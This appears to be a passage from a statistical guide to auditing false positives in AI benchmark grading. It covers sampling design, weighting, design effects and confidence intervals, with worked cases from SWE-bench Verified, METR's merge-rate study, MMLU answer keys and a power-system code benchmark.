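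The adjusted figure can also be read as a simple comparison with human work, which requires none of these assumptions. But then 33.4% is not the share of patches that a project would merge, and the human patches set a high standard. They had already passed review, whereas the models had one attempt and no feedback. A reader commenting on *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an online essay about METR's data, suspected that maintainers accept fewer than half of human contributions on the first pass. If the baseline were 50%, the gap would be 12 points, assuming that those first drafts still passed every test. The gap would disappear at a baseline of about 39%.

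METR's intervals also treat the 68% baseline as exact, although it comes from only 47 patches. The 95% interval for 32 out of 47 is about 54% to 80%. Varying only the baseline across that range gives gaps between 15 and 29 points. Adding this uncertainty to METR's own raises the standard error from 2.7 to about 4.3 points and widens the 95% interval from 19–30 to 16–33. The gap is still clearly above zero, so METR's main finding holds, but the study isn't precise enough to justify the decimal in "24.2". The raw gap of 34.9 points is unaffected because it doesn't use the baseline.

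### Counting only functional failures

METR counts a patch that fails the grader as a failure on both of its measures, so the raw gap of 34.9 points consists entirely of patches that passed the grader but were refused by maintainers. A functional standard would count only the refusals for code that does not work. The gap would then be about 17 points if half of the refusals were for that reason and about 9 if a quarter were.

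METR published the reasons for refusal as a chart without printed percentages, so the exact fraction due to functional errors is unavailable. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals were due to basic functional errors. Other audits of SWE-bench Verified give a rough range. If 11.0% of passing patches are functionally wrong, the gap from functional errors is about 6 points. If the share is 26.8%, which *SWE-Proof* found using purpose-written tests, the gap is about 15 points. These shares come from other agents and may not fit METR's five models, but they suggest that more than half of the raw gap concerns code that works.

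METR reported one result for a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This reduced the raw gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the gap came from patches that maintainers rejected but considered nearly finished. Around 85% of the human patches met the same standard, and dividing by that rate would reduce the gap to about 18 points. A serious style problem can also keep a patch below 80%, so the standard is not purely functional.

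The choice of standard would affect some models more than others. Maintainers accepted more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. Counting only functional failures as false positives would therefore remove much of GPT-5's shortfall but little of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

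### Usefulness or a different question

The argument for the merge standard is that people want to know how much work an agent can save them. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the grader and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. If a software company's reviewers are similar to these four, the longer figure would badly mislead someone forecasting the effect of coding agents on that company.

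Critics can reply that the benchmark was never meant to measure whether a patch would be merged. In OpenAI's description of SWE-bench Verified, an edit fully resolves an issue if it passes two sets of tests, one for the fix and one for the surrounding code, so style is not a criterion. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, interviewed in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), noted that maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code. He attributed the refusals over quality to subjectivity: "What is good or bad code style comes down to the maintainer's opinion." Another reader of the essay on METR's data called "mergeable" vague, since a large professional project may refuse code that a person working alone would merge at once.

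This objection is convincing for patches rejected over style, but not for patches that fail to fix the issue. The tests are meant to check whether a patch resolves the issue, so a patch that passes them without doing so is an error by the benchmark's own standard. FrontierCode makes judging style somewhat fairer, because its prompts include the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. An auditor correcting a SWE-bench score should therefore subtract only functional failures and report the merge rate separately.

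METR's claims are narrower than those in headlines about its study. It does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. It studied part of one benchmark with one agent setup, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, a co-author, wrote on X that AI capabilities double every three to six months, fast enough to close even a tenfold gap quickly.

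METR is most cautious about the trend. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. *Are LLMs not getting better?* went much further, arguing from the same merge rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year, because a flat line predicted the rates better than a rising one. But that comparison rests on five data points from a mixture of flagship and mid-range models.

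## How the sample is drawn

After writing a rule for false positives, the auditor decides which outputs to read. In the worked example, 8 wrong answers among 100 led to an estimate of about 32 among 400. That estimate is sound only if the auditor drew the 100 from those same 400 by a random procedure with known probabilities.

### The frame and the unit

The sampling frame is the list of outputs from which the auditor draws, here the 400 passes. It should contain every pass that contributes to the reported accuracy, once each, and nothing else. If the logs of 50 passes are missing, the audit covers only the other 350, and extending its result to the missing 50 requires an extra assumption. The Minerva team had this problem on a larger scale, since they drew 25 solutions from a frame of 270 problems but applied the result to about 2,000.

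The sampling unit is what one line of the list represents. For a score based on single attempts, it should be the output. For pass@k, it should be the question together with all its passing attempts, because one sound attempt is enough to justify the credit. To draw conclusions about software projects in general, an auditor has to treat the repository (one project's code) as the unit. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 such units, since its 500 tasks come from 12 repositories.

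The first items in a file are not a random sample. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K and found about 30 invalid. In nearly all of these, the grader mishandled the format of an answer, and only about two had ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. An earlier review had found ambiguous wording or a wrong key in 88 of 997 questions. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain two or fewer such questions less than 1% of the time. Either the start of the file is cleaner than the rest, or the two groups of reviewers applied different standards.

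### Random draws and weights

For a simple random sample without replacement, the auditor numbers the passes from 1 to 400, shuffles the numbers with a program, and reads the 100 passes whose numbers come first. No pass appears twice, and every possible set of 100 is equally likely. If the auditor records the seed, the number that starts the random generator, others can repeat the draw.

Write N for the number of passes in the frame and n for the number the auditor reads. Each pass has a chance of n/N of selection, so each label represents N/n passes. That factor is its weight:

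estimated false positives = (N/n) × errors found = (400/100) × 8 = 32

In a stratified sample, the weights can differ. Take the earlier split into 300 easy passes and 100 hard ones, with 50 read from each, and suppose that the auditor finds one wrong answer among the easy passes and seven among the hard ones. An easy label then has a weight of 300/50 = 6 and a hard label a weight of 100/50 = 2. The estimate is 6 × 1 + 2 × 7 = 20 false positives, or 5% of the passes, and the corrected accuracy is 76%. An auditor who forgot the weights would see 8 errors in 100 and report 73.6%. In general:

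estimated share = Σ (N_h/N) × p_h

Here N_h is the number of passes in stratum h, p_h is the share of that stratum's sample found wrong, and Σ sums over all strata.

### Several outputs for one question

If the 400 passes are instead four attempts at each of 100 questions, the auditor could save time by drawing 25 questions and reading all four attempts at each, since checking a second solution to a familiar problem is quick. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary more between draws than if the auditor drew 100 passes individually. If a misleading question produces one false positive, it probably produces others, so the fourth label on a question adds less information than the first.

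The design effect measures this loss. It is the variance of the estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per question, and ρ is the correlation between labels on the same question. The labels are unrelated when ρ is 0, so no precision is lost, and all labels on a question agree when ρ is 1. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 100 labels give only as much precision as 100/2.5 = 40 independent ones.

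The auditor can avoid the penalty by drawing 100 individual outputs from the 400, provided the conclusion concerns only those 400. The penalty still applies if the evaluator wants to predict how the model would do on new questions of the same kind, because the 400 outputs come from just 100 questions.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) shows how much correlation between replies to the same question can widen a confidence interval. The study tested five models on 59 questions whose answers an official correction had changed. Of the 127 replies that committed to one version, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. The 95% interval is 36% to 54% if the replies are independent, but 31% to 60% when the researchers resample whole questions. The squared ratio of the widths implies a design effect of about 2.6, so the 127 replies carry about as much information as 49 independent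 ones.

When clusters are large, even a weak correlation within them can widen the interval considerably. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find the file that needs changing more often on SWE-bench Verified tasks than on similar tasks from the same repositories. Over 100 matched pairs, GPT-4.1's success rate was 10 points higher on the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The interval ran from −3 to 23 points when they resampled pairs, and from −13 to 33 when they resampled the ten repositories first. The difference in width implies a design effect of about 3.2, which a within-repository correlation of only 0.24 would produce with ten pairs per repository.

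### Why a targeted review cannot be projected

Auditors often prefer to read the outputs or questions that look most suspicious, because they find more errors per hour that way. However, the error rate they find applies only to those items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured how often official answers were disputed in VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Its stricter threshold counts an official answer as disputed if at most three of ten annotators gave it. By that threshold, 13% of all questions had disputed answers, compared with 53% of the questions that every tested model failed.

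EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 1, 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved.

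The researchers chose these 69 questions because all 12 models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. Of the 69 keys, 63 (91%) were wrong, but that rate gives no information about the other 5,337 questions, where the models did not all agree on an answer that contradicted the key. Projecting it onto all 5,406 questions would give about 4,936 wrong keys, an estimate the sample can't support.

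The study supports only a minimum estimate of the share of wrong keys. The 63 wrong keys affect 1.2% of the questions. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected 85 keys among the same questions, and the unanimity test caught only 34 of them. Adding the 51 it missed brings the known wrong keys to 114, or 2.1%.

The test's catch rate also gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. The test caught 34 of 85 known errors, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all wrong keys, then 63 is 40% of the total, which is about 158, or 2.9%. This assumes the errors the experts found are typical. Experts and models probably both find obvious errors more easily, in which case the real total is higher. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, re-annotated 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects and estimated that 6.49% contain errors, though it counted more kinds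 of flaw than a wrong key.

The 69 questions are also of limited use for correcting reported accuracy. All 12 models contradicted the key on every one, so none of their answers was graded as a pass. The wrong keys made the models' scores too low, but reading these questions could not reveal a false positive (a wrong answer graded as correct).

Unanimous disagreement is also not always as reliable as it was here. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing. The paper therefore calls such questions "candidates". *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Only one had independent evidence that its answer key was wrong.

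### The Stanford flagging method

Truong and colleagues, who work at Stanford, use a subtler signal than unanimity. They start with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 for right or wrong. Reporting a model's average score makes sense if a single underlying ability explains the results. Under that assumption, the chance of a right answer follows the Rasch model:

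P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. A higher θ raises the chance of a correct answer on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, its correlation with the other questions turns negative, and the method ranks it as suspicious. The cause may be a wrong answer key, but a sound question that tests an unusual skill can produce the same pattern.

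Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the most flaws among them, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. Stanford AI Lab presents this figure as a measure of practical value to reviewers who can read only a limited number of questions. It is a good measure of that, but it is not the benchmark's error rate. The nine benchmarks range from 252 to 5,693 questions, so 42 known flaws could be anywhere from 0.7% to 17% of a benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the unread questions may also have flaws.

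The review also cannot show how many flaws remain. GSM8K has 88 known invalid questions, so a reviewer who reads 50 questions could find at most 57% of the invalid ones, even with a perfect ranking. Truong and colleagues found that no single statistical signal uncovered all 88, and their expert found 16 more that the earlier review had missed.

### Sampling the remainder as well

An auditor can keep the efficiency of targeting and still get a valid estimate. The suspicious items become one stratum, which the auditor reads in full, and the remaining items become another, from which the auditor draws at random:

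estimated errors = errors among the flagged items + (N_u/n_u) × errors in the sample of unflagged items

N_u is the number of unflagged items, and n_u is the number of those that the auditor reads. Suppose Yue and Vance drew 300 of the 5,337 undisputed questions and found six wrong keys. Each label would have a weight of N_u/n_u, or about 17.8, so the six would represent about 107 wrong keys. With the 63 from the disputed group, the total would be about 170, or 3.1% of all the questions.

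*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used this kind of sample, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. The model checked the answer keys of 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve solved. The researchers shuffled the three groups together and hid the models' answers so that the auditor could not tell which questions were under suspicion. After a second review, 65 of the 107 missed questions, 60 of the 445 disputed ones and none of the 60 solved ones were still flagged. The pooled share, 125 of 612, does not estimate the error share of the whole benchmark, because the sample over-represents suspicious questions. The lack of flags among the solved questions suggests that few flaws lie outside the suspicious groups, although finding none in 60 is still compatible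 with an error share of almost 5%.

Yang and colleagues tested a scorer for memorised solutions that credited a model with reproducing a known fix only if the output contained an exact copy of a distinctive line from the fix. To learn how many reproductions the scorer missed, two of the researchers read part of each model's 84 outputs. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they read both exact matches, all 6 looser matches and the 15 other outputs that most resembled the fix. They then drew 20 at random from the remaining 61, so each of those 20 had a weight of 61/20 = 3.05. The other 23 outputs they read each had a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 23 + 20 × 3.05 = 84.

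They wanted the scorer's sensitivity, the share of genuine reproductions that it detects. Their estimator divides the weighted number of detected reproductions by the weighted number of all reproductions:

sensitivity = Σ w_i y_i d_i / Σ w_i y_i

For output i, w_i is the weight, y_i is 1 if both readers saw a reproduction, and d_i is 1 if the scorer detected it. For GPT-4.1, the readers found three reproductions, and the scorer had detected one of them. The unweighted share is 1/3, but the weighted estimate is 1/(1 + 1 + 3.20) = 0.19. The weighted estimate is lower because one missed reproduction was in the random part of the sample, which for this model was 20 of 64 outputs, each with a weight of 64/20 = 3.20.

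A single label therefore moved the estimate from 33% to 19%. One label can matter this much when a small sample represents a large remainder. The sample was still worth drawing, because without those 20 outputs the researchers would have put the sensitivity at 50%. But three reproductions are too few for a firm conclusion. The interval for the plain share runs from 1% to 91%, and Yang and colleagues declined to rely on the scorer.

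### Two stages on SWE-bench Verified

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, by Wang, Pradel and Liu, used two-stage targeting to reach its figure of 11.0% wrong patches. First, a program called PatchDiff uses differential testing to compare each passing patch with the developers' own fix. It has a language model write tests that might give different results on the two versions, and keeps a test only if one version passes all 20 runs and the other fails at least once. The researchers then inspected some of the flagged patches by hand.

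| Step | Patches |
|---|---|
| Passing patches from three coding tools | 877 |
| Flagged by differential testing | 260 |
| Flagged patches inspected by hand | 77 |
| Judged wrong | 22 |
| Projected wrong among all flagged patches: 260 × 22/77 | about 74 |
| Unflagged patches that fail the developers' other tests | 23 |
| Estimated wrong patches | about 97 |

The 23 come from a separate check. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so the researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests. This exposed 68 wrong patches, 45 of which PatchDiff had already flagged.

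About 97 wrong patches in 877 is 11%. The three tools' average reported accuracy was 58.5%, and 11.0% of that gives the paper's inflation figure of 6.4 percentage points. (The abstract gives 6.2.)

The paper assumes that wrong patches are spread evenly among the flagged ones. Drawing the 77 at random would make that assumption unnecessary. But the estimate could use more of the available information, because the researchers already knew that 45 of the 260 were wrong. The sample included 11 of those 45, slightly fewer than its size would predict. Of the other 66 patches in the sample, 11 were wrong. Applying that rate to the 215 patches not already known to be wrong gives 215 × 11/66, or about 36. Adding the known 45 and 23 gives 104 wrong patches, which is 11.8% of the passes and an inflation of 6.9 points.

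Two groups of patches could change the result much more. The first is the 51 of the 77 inspected patches that the researchers could not judge right or wrong, usually because the bug report did not specify the behaviour in question. The projection counts none of them as wrong. The second is the 594 patches that neither PatchDiff nor the extra tests had flagged. No one inspected a sample of these, and if 5% were wrong, the estimate would rise from 11% to about 14.5%. Checking even 60 of them by hand would have supported the projection much better.

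### The power-system audit

*Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) reports an audit of this kind. Its benchmark has 2,000 tasks in which a model writes a program to analyse an electricity grid. The grader checks only whether the program's final number is close enough to the reference. The auditors counted a pass as a false positive if the program had not carried out the requested analysis. For example, one task asked for a simplified "DC" calculation, but the program requested it with a setting that the software ignored. The full AC calculation ran instead, and its result was still close enough to pass.

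The researchers drew 610 passes from three frames, using fixed seeds, before anyone labelled them:

- 400 from ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) using the researchers' full method, which supplies documentation and repairs failed programs
- 60 from four commercial models using the same method
- 150 from open-weight models using a plain method of repair

Within each frame, the researchers divided the passes by model capability and, in at least the first and third frames, by task type. Five automatic checks flagged 332 of the 610 passes for two power engineers to label independently. The researchers then reviewed all 278 unflagged passes.

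After the researchers set aside 38 passes on defective tasks, 143 of the remaining 572 passes (25.0%) were false positives. The automatic checks had missed 14 of these, so an audit of only the flagged passes would have put the share at 22.6%. Relying on the checks without any human review would have put it at 52%, because they flagged 299 of the 572 passes.

To project from the sample to a frame, Wu and colleagues used the Hájek estimator, a weighted ratio:

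estimated share = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

Here y_i is 1 if pass i is a false positive and 0 otherwise, and w_i, the number of passes that pass i represents, is one divided by its chance of selection. The numerator sums the weights of the false positives, and the denominator sums the weights of all passes with valid labels. The denominator is also an estimate, because the researchers knew how many passes were in the frame but not how many of the unread ones were on defective tasks.

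The weights made a clear difference for the ten open-weight models:

| Group of models | Valid passes read | False positives | Share in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion parameters | 60 | 26 | 43.3% |
| 7–32 billion | 105 | 23 | 21.9% |
| 70–120 billion | 96 | 18 | 18.8% |
| Upper group of three models | 114 | 17 | 14.9% |
| All, unweighted | 375 | 84 | 22.4% |
| All, weighted | | | 18.5% |

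The smallest models rarely pass, so they account for only 2% of the passes in the frame, but they supplied 15% of the sample. The ten models' average score of 49.2% implies about 9,800 passes, so each label from the smallest models represents only about three passes, while the average label from the others represents about 28. Oversampling the smallest models let the researchers estimate those models' error share separately, and weighting the labels kept the oversampling from distorting the overall figure. The formula for corrected accuracy lowers the average from 49.2% to 40.1% with the weighted error share, and would lower it to 38.2% with the unweighted share.

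### Stopping early and regrouping the labels

Even a well-drawn sample can give a biased estimate if the auditor decides when to stop based on the labels so far. Suppose that 32 of the 400 passes are false positives and the auditor plans to read 100, but stops after 50 if no more than two are wrong. About a fifth of such audits would stop early, and their estimates of the false-positive share would average 3.2%. Across all audits, the average estimate would be 7.4% instead of 8%.

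Reading until a fixed number of errors has been found biases the estimated error rate upward, because the last answer read is always wrong. If the auditor stops at the eighth wrong answer and it is the hundredth answer read from those graded as passes, the estimate should be (8 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 7.1%, rather than 8/100. Leaving out the last answer removes the bias. Stopping for a reason unrelated to the labels, such as a lack of time, does not bias the estimate if the auditor has been reading in random order, since the passes read so far are still a random sample.

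An auditor can extend a sample after seeing some results, but the final analysis must account for the earlier look. Wu and colleagues did this in a separate comparison of their full method with plain repair on the same tasks. After seeing results from 120 pairs of programs, they set the rules for 50 more pairs from the upper group of models before generating any new data. The full method's advantage in that group was 12 points both before and after the extension. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, was 0.0075. Correcting for six looks at the data raised it to about 0.045.

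Choosing strata after seeing the labels causes a similar problem. Suppose an auditor reads ten passes on each of ten topics, and the true false-positive share is 8% on every topic. By chance alone, the worst topic would show a share of about 23% on average. An auditor who makes that topic a stratum and reports its share as a finding has mistaken noise for a weakness of the model. The auditor can also bias the overall estimate by trying several groupings and keeping the one that gives the most welcome result.

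Regrouping is valid when the groups do not depend on the hand labels and the auditor knows their sizes in the whole frame. The 45 flagged patches that failed the developers' other tests meet both conditions because those test results were available for all 877 patches before the hand inspection began. If a topic makes up 15% of the passes but, by chance, 20% of the sample, weighting it back to 15% usually makes the estimate more precise. The auditor should choose the topics before reading the first answer.

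## Confidence intervals and bounds on the true score

In the worked example, 8 of the 100 audited passes were wrong, so the estimated false-positive share was 8%. A confidence interval around that share also gives a range for the corrected accuracy. The choice of formula matters more here than in most surveys because a good grader makes few errors, so the auditor may have only a handful to count. Many evaluators skip this step. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

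### The exact interval

The standard cautious method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. It contains every value of the true share that could plausibly have produced the observed count.

Suppose the true share were 3.5%. Only 2.5% of random samples of 100 would then contain 8 or more false positives, and for any lower share the chance would be smaller still, so the auditor rules out everything below 3.5%. At the other end, if the true share were 15.2%, only 2.5% of samples would contain 8 or fewer. The interval therefore runs from 3.5% to 15.2%. In general, for x errors among n labels, the lower limit φ_L and the upper limit φ_U are the solutions of:

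Σ (k = x to n) C(n,k) φ_L^k (1 − φ_L)^(n−k) = 0.025

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n,k) φ_U^k (1 − φ_U)^(n−k) = 0.025

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the auditor finds no errors, the lower limit is zero. The limits are also quantiles of the beta distribution, so a spreadsheet can compute them without solving the equations. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.025, 8, 93) gives the lower limit for 8 of 100, and BETA.INV(0.975, 9, 92) gives the upper limit.

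The method is called exact because the interval contains the true share in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that share is. Counts are whole numbers, so the tail probabilities can't be set to exactly 2.5% for every share. The method keeps them at or below 2.5%, which makes the interval somewhat wider.

### Why the textbook formula fails

Most introductory courses teach a simpler interval, based on the normal distribution. Write φ̂ for the observed share, x/n:

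φ̂ ± 1.96 × √(φ̂(1 − φ̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error. For 8 of 100 it is 2.7 points, and the interval is 2.7% to 13.3%. Both ends are lower than those of the exact interval, and the difference at the upper end is more harmful because it makes the grader look better than the evidence allows.

The formula calculates the standard error from the observed share of errors. If a sample happens to contain unusually few errors, both the estimate and the standard error are too small, so the interval is centered too low and is too narrow to include the true share. If the sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width.

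| Errors in 100 | Exact | Wilson | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| 8 | 3.5% to 15.2% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 2.7% to 13.3% |

A common rule of thumb permits the normal formula when the expected number of errors is at least five. An audit of 100 passes with a true error share of 5% just meets that condition. But about 12% of such samples contain two errors or fewer, and the 95% normal interval then ends below 5%. Overall, the interval contains the true share only 88% of the time. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found that the formula's coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the truth, is erratic. They concluded that the usual textbook rules for when the formula is safe "cannot be trusted".

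For small samples they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Wilson's method, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from the share being tested. The limits are the two values of φ at which the observed share is exactly 1.96 standard errors away:

(φ̂ − φ)² = z² φ(1 − φ)/n, with z = 1.96

This is a quadratic equation in φ, and its solutions are:

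[φ̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(φ̂(1 − φ̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 of 100, the Wilson interval is 4.1% to 15.0%. Its centre is 9.6% instead of 8%, and this shift keeps the interval from collapsing when the count is low. The Wilson interval is slightly narrower than the exact one, but its coverage is only approximately 95% and can fall below that for some shares. An auditor who needs guaranteed coverage should use the exact interval. Otherwise, the Wilson interval is a good default.

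Simulations designed for language-model evaluations also support Wilson's interval. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) generated 80,000 artificial sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.) Even with 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's interval performed well throughout. The 92.5% is an average that includes accuracies near 50%, where the normal formula works best, so it understates the problem for an audit with a low false-positive share. Arawjo's simulations, mostly of samples of 15 to 100, also favour Wilson's interval for pass/fail data.

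Miller (2024), in the influential guide *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, but assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the normal formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so the two positions seem compatible. An audit of such a benchmark can still be too small for the formula, because its sample is the 100 labels, not the thousands of questions.

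### When the audit finds no errors

Suppose all 100 audited passes turn out to be correct. The estimated false-positive share is zero, but that doesn't establish that the grader never errs. If the true share is φ, the chance of drawing 100 correct passes in a row is (1 − φ)^100. The auditor can rule out any share for which this chance is below 5%:

(1 − φ)^n = 0.05, so φ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 clean passes, it gives an upper limit of 3%, compared with the exact value of 2.95%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

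The rule is common in medicine, where researchers need to report on side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it but also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to an audit, because if the auditor skims the solutions, 3/n bounds only the rate of errors that skimming would catch.

The rule of three is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk at the upper end. An auditor who wants to say only that the share is no higher than some figure can use it, and the same calculation works for other counts. This table gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the false-positive share by the exact method:

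| Errors found | 25 read | 50 read | 100 read | 200 read | 400 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 12.1% | 6.2% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 19.9% | 10.2% | 5.2% | 2.6% |

A sample of 25 with no errors can't exclude a false-positive share of 11%, which is higher than the estimate in the worked example. Finding five errors in 200 gives a smaller upper limit than finding two in 100, even though the observed rate is slightly higher (2.5% versus 2%). It takes hundreds of passes to show that a grader is good, though reading a few dozen is enough to discover a very bad one.

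### The gain from a finite list

The formulas so far treat each label as a draw from an infinite population of passes. The worked example has only 400 passes, and the auditor has read 100 of them. The 8 errors found are known, so the only uncertainty is how many errors are in the other 300.

The distribution for this case is the hypergeometric, which describes draws without replacement. Write F for the number of passes in the frame and M for the unknown number of false positives among them. The chance of finding exactly x in a sample of n is:

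P(x) = C(M,x) × C(F − M, n − x) / C(F,n)

The auditor then tests every whole number M from 0 to 400 as before. If the list contained 16 false positives, the chance of finding 8 or more would be 2.46%, which just rules out 16. If it contained 57, the chance of finding 8 or fewer would also be 2.46%, which rules out 57. The interval is therefore 17 to 56 false positives, or 4.3% to 14.0% of the passes, compared with 3.5% to 15.2% when the auditor ignores the size of the list.

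For a quick approximation, the auditor can multiply the standard error by √((F − n)/(F − 1)). Here that factor is 0.87, so the interval shrinks by about 13%. The gain is negligible when the sample is a small part of the list and grows as the sample approaches the whole. If no errors turn up, the one-sided upper limits are:

| Passes read out of 400 | Endless supply | List of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10 passes (2.5%) |
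| 200 | 1.5% | 4 passes (1.0%) |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 passes (0.5%) |
| 400 | 0.7% | 0 passes |

The intervals above allow a 2.5% risk in each tail, but splitting the risk unevenly can shorten them without losing the guarantee. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) finds, for each possible M, the shortest range of counts that has at least a 95% chance of containing x. The confidence interval consists of the values of M whose range includes the observed count. No other exact intervals are shorter when averaged over all possible counts, and the accompanying R package, hyperMCI, computes them. *Shortest fixed-width confidence intervals for a bounded parameter* (2025) covers intervals that must have the same width whatever the count, which would suit an auditor who has to promise a precision in advance.

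The finite list also reduces the number of labels needed. In the example, estimating the run's corrected accuracy to within about 2 points either way would take about 450 labels if the supply of passes were endless, which is more than the 400 passes on the list. With the finite-population correction, about 213 labels are enough.

### From the share to the score

To carry the interval over to the score, the auditor puts each limit into the formula for corrected accuracy. The high limit for the share becomes the low limit for the accuracy:

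0.80 × (1 − 0.152) = 67.9%

0.80 × (1 − 0.035) = 77.2%

The estimate of 73.6% has a 95% interval of 67.9% to 77.2%. Accounting for the list being finite narrows this to between 344 and 383 correct outputs out of 500, or 68.8% to 76.6%. Both intervals exclude the reported 80%, as they must once the auditor has found one genuine error.

This calculation treats the reported accuracy as a fixed number, which is right if the goal is to estimate how many of these 500 answers were correct. The grader passed 400 of them, and an auditor who read all 400 would know the corrected accuracy with no sampling error.

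Readers of a benchmark usually want to know how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. A different draw of 500 would have produced a different reported accuracy, perhaps 78% or 82%, so the reported 80% is an estimate of the model's accuracy on the super-population.

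*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) illustrates the distinction. It describes a system that checks solutions to expert-level problems and certifies those it accepts. The system certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, and the paper gives a Wilson interval of 84.5% to 95.4% for the share that matched. The researchers had graded all 105, so they knew exactly how many matched, and the interval makes sense only as a statement about other problems. The false positive share is 9 of 105, or 8.6%, with an interval of 4.6% to 15.5%, almost the same as in the worked example.

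### The variance for the wider population

For the wider population, the estimate has two sources of error: the choice of questions and the choice of passes to audit. Let p be the reported accuracy, φ the false-positive share, N the number of questions (500) and n the number of labels (100). The corrected accuracy is p(1 − φ). If p changes by one point, the corrected accuracy changes by (1 − φ) points, and if φ changes by one point, it changes by p points in the other direction. Squaring these multipliers, applying them to the two variances and adding the results gives:

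variance = (1 − φ)² p(1 − p)/N + p² φ(1 − φ)/n

This approximation is called the delta method. In the example:

0.92² × 0.80 × 0.20/500 = 0.000271

0.80² × 0.08 × 0.92/100 = 0.000471

The total variance is 0.000742, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. The audit alone would give 2.2 points. The normal 95% interval around 73.6% is 68.3% to 78.9%, which is wider than the range for this run and reaches closer to the reported score.

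The formula contains no correction for the finite list, because the 400 passes are themselves only a sample from the wider population. Reading all of them would reduce the standard error from 2.7 to 2.0 points, but the rest would remain. If the evaluator can afford to double only one of the two samples, doubling the audit to 200 labels brings the standard error down to 2.3 points, while doubling the benchmark to 1,000 questions brings it down to 2.5. (The design effect from related questions would increase the variance of both parts.)

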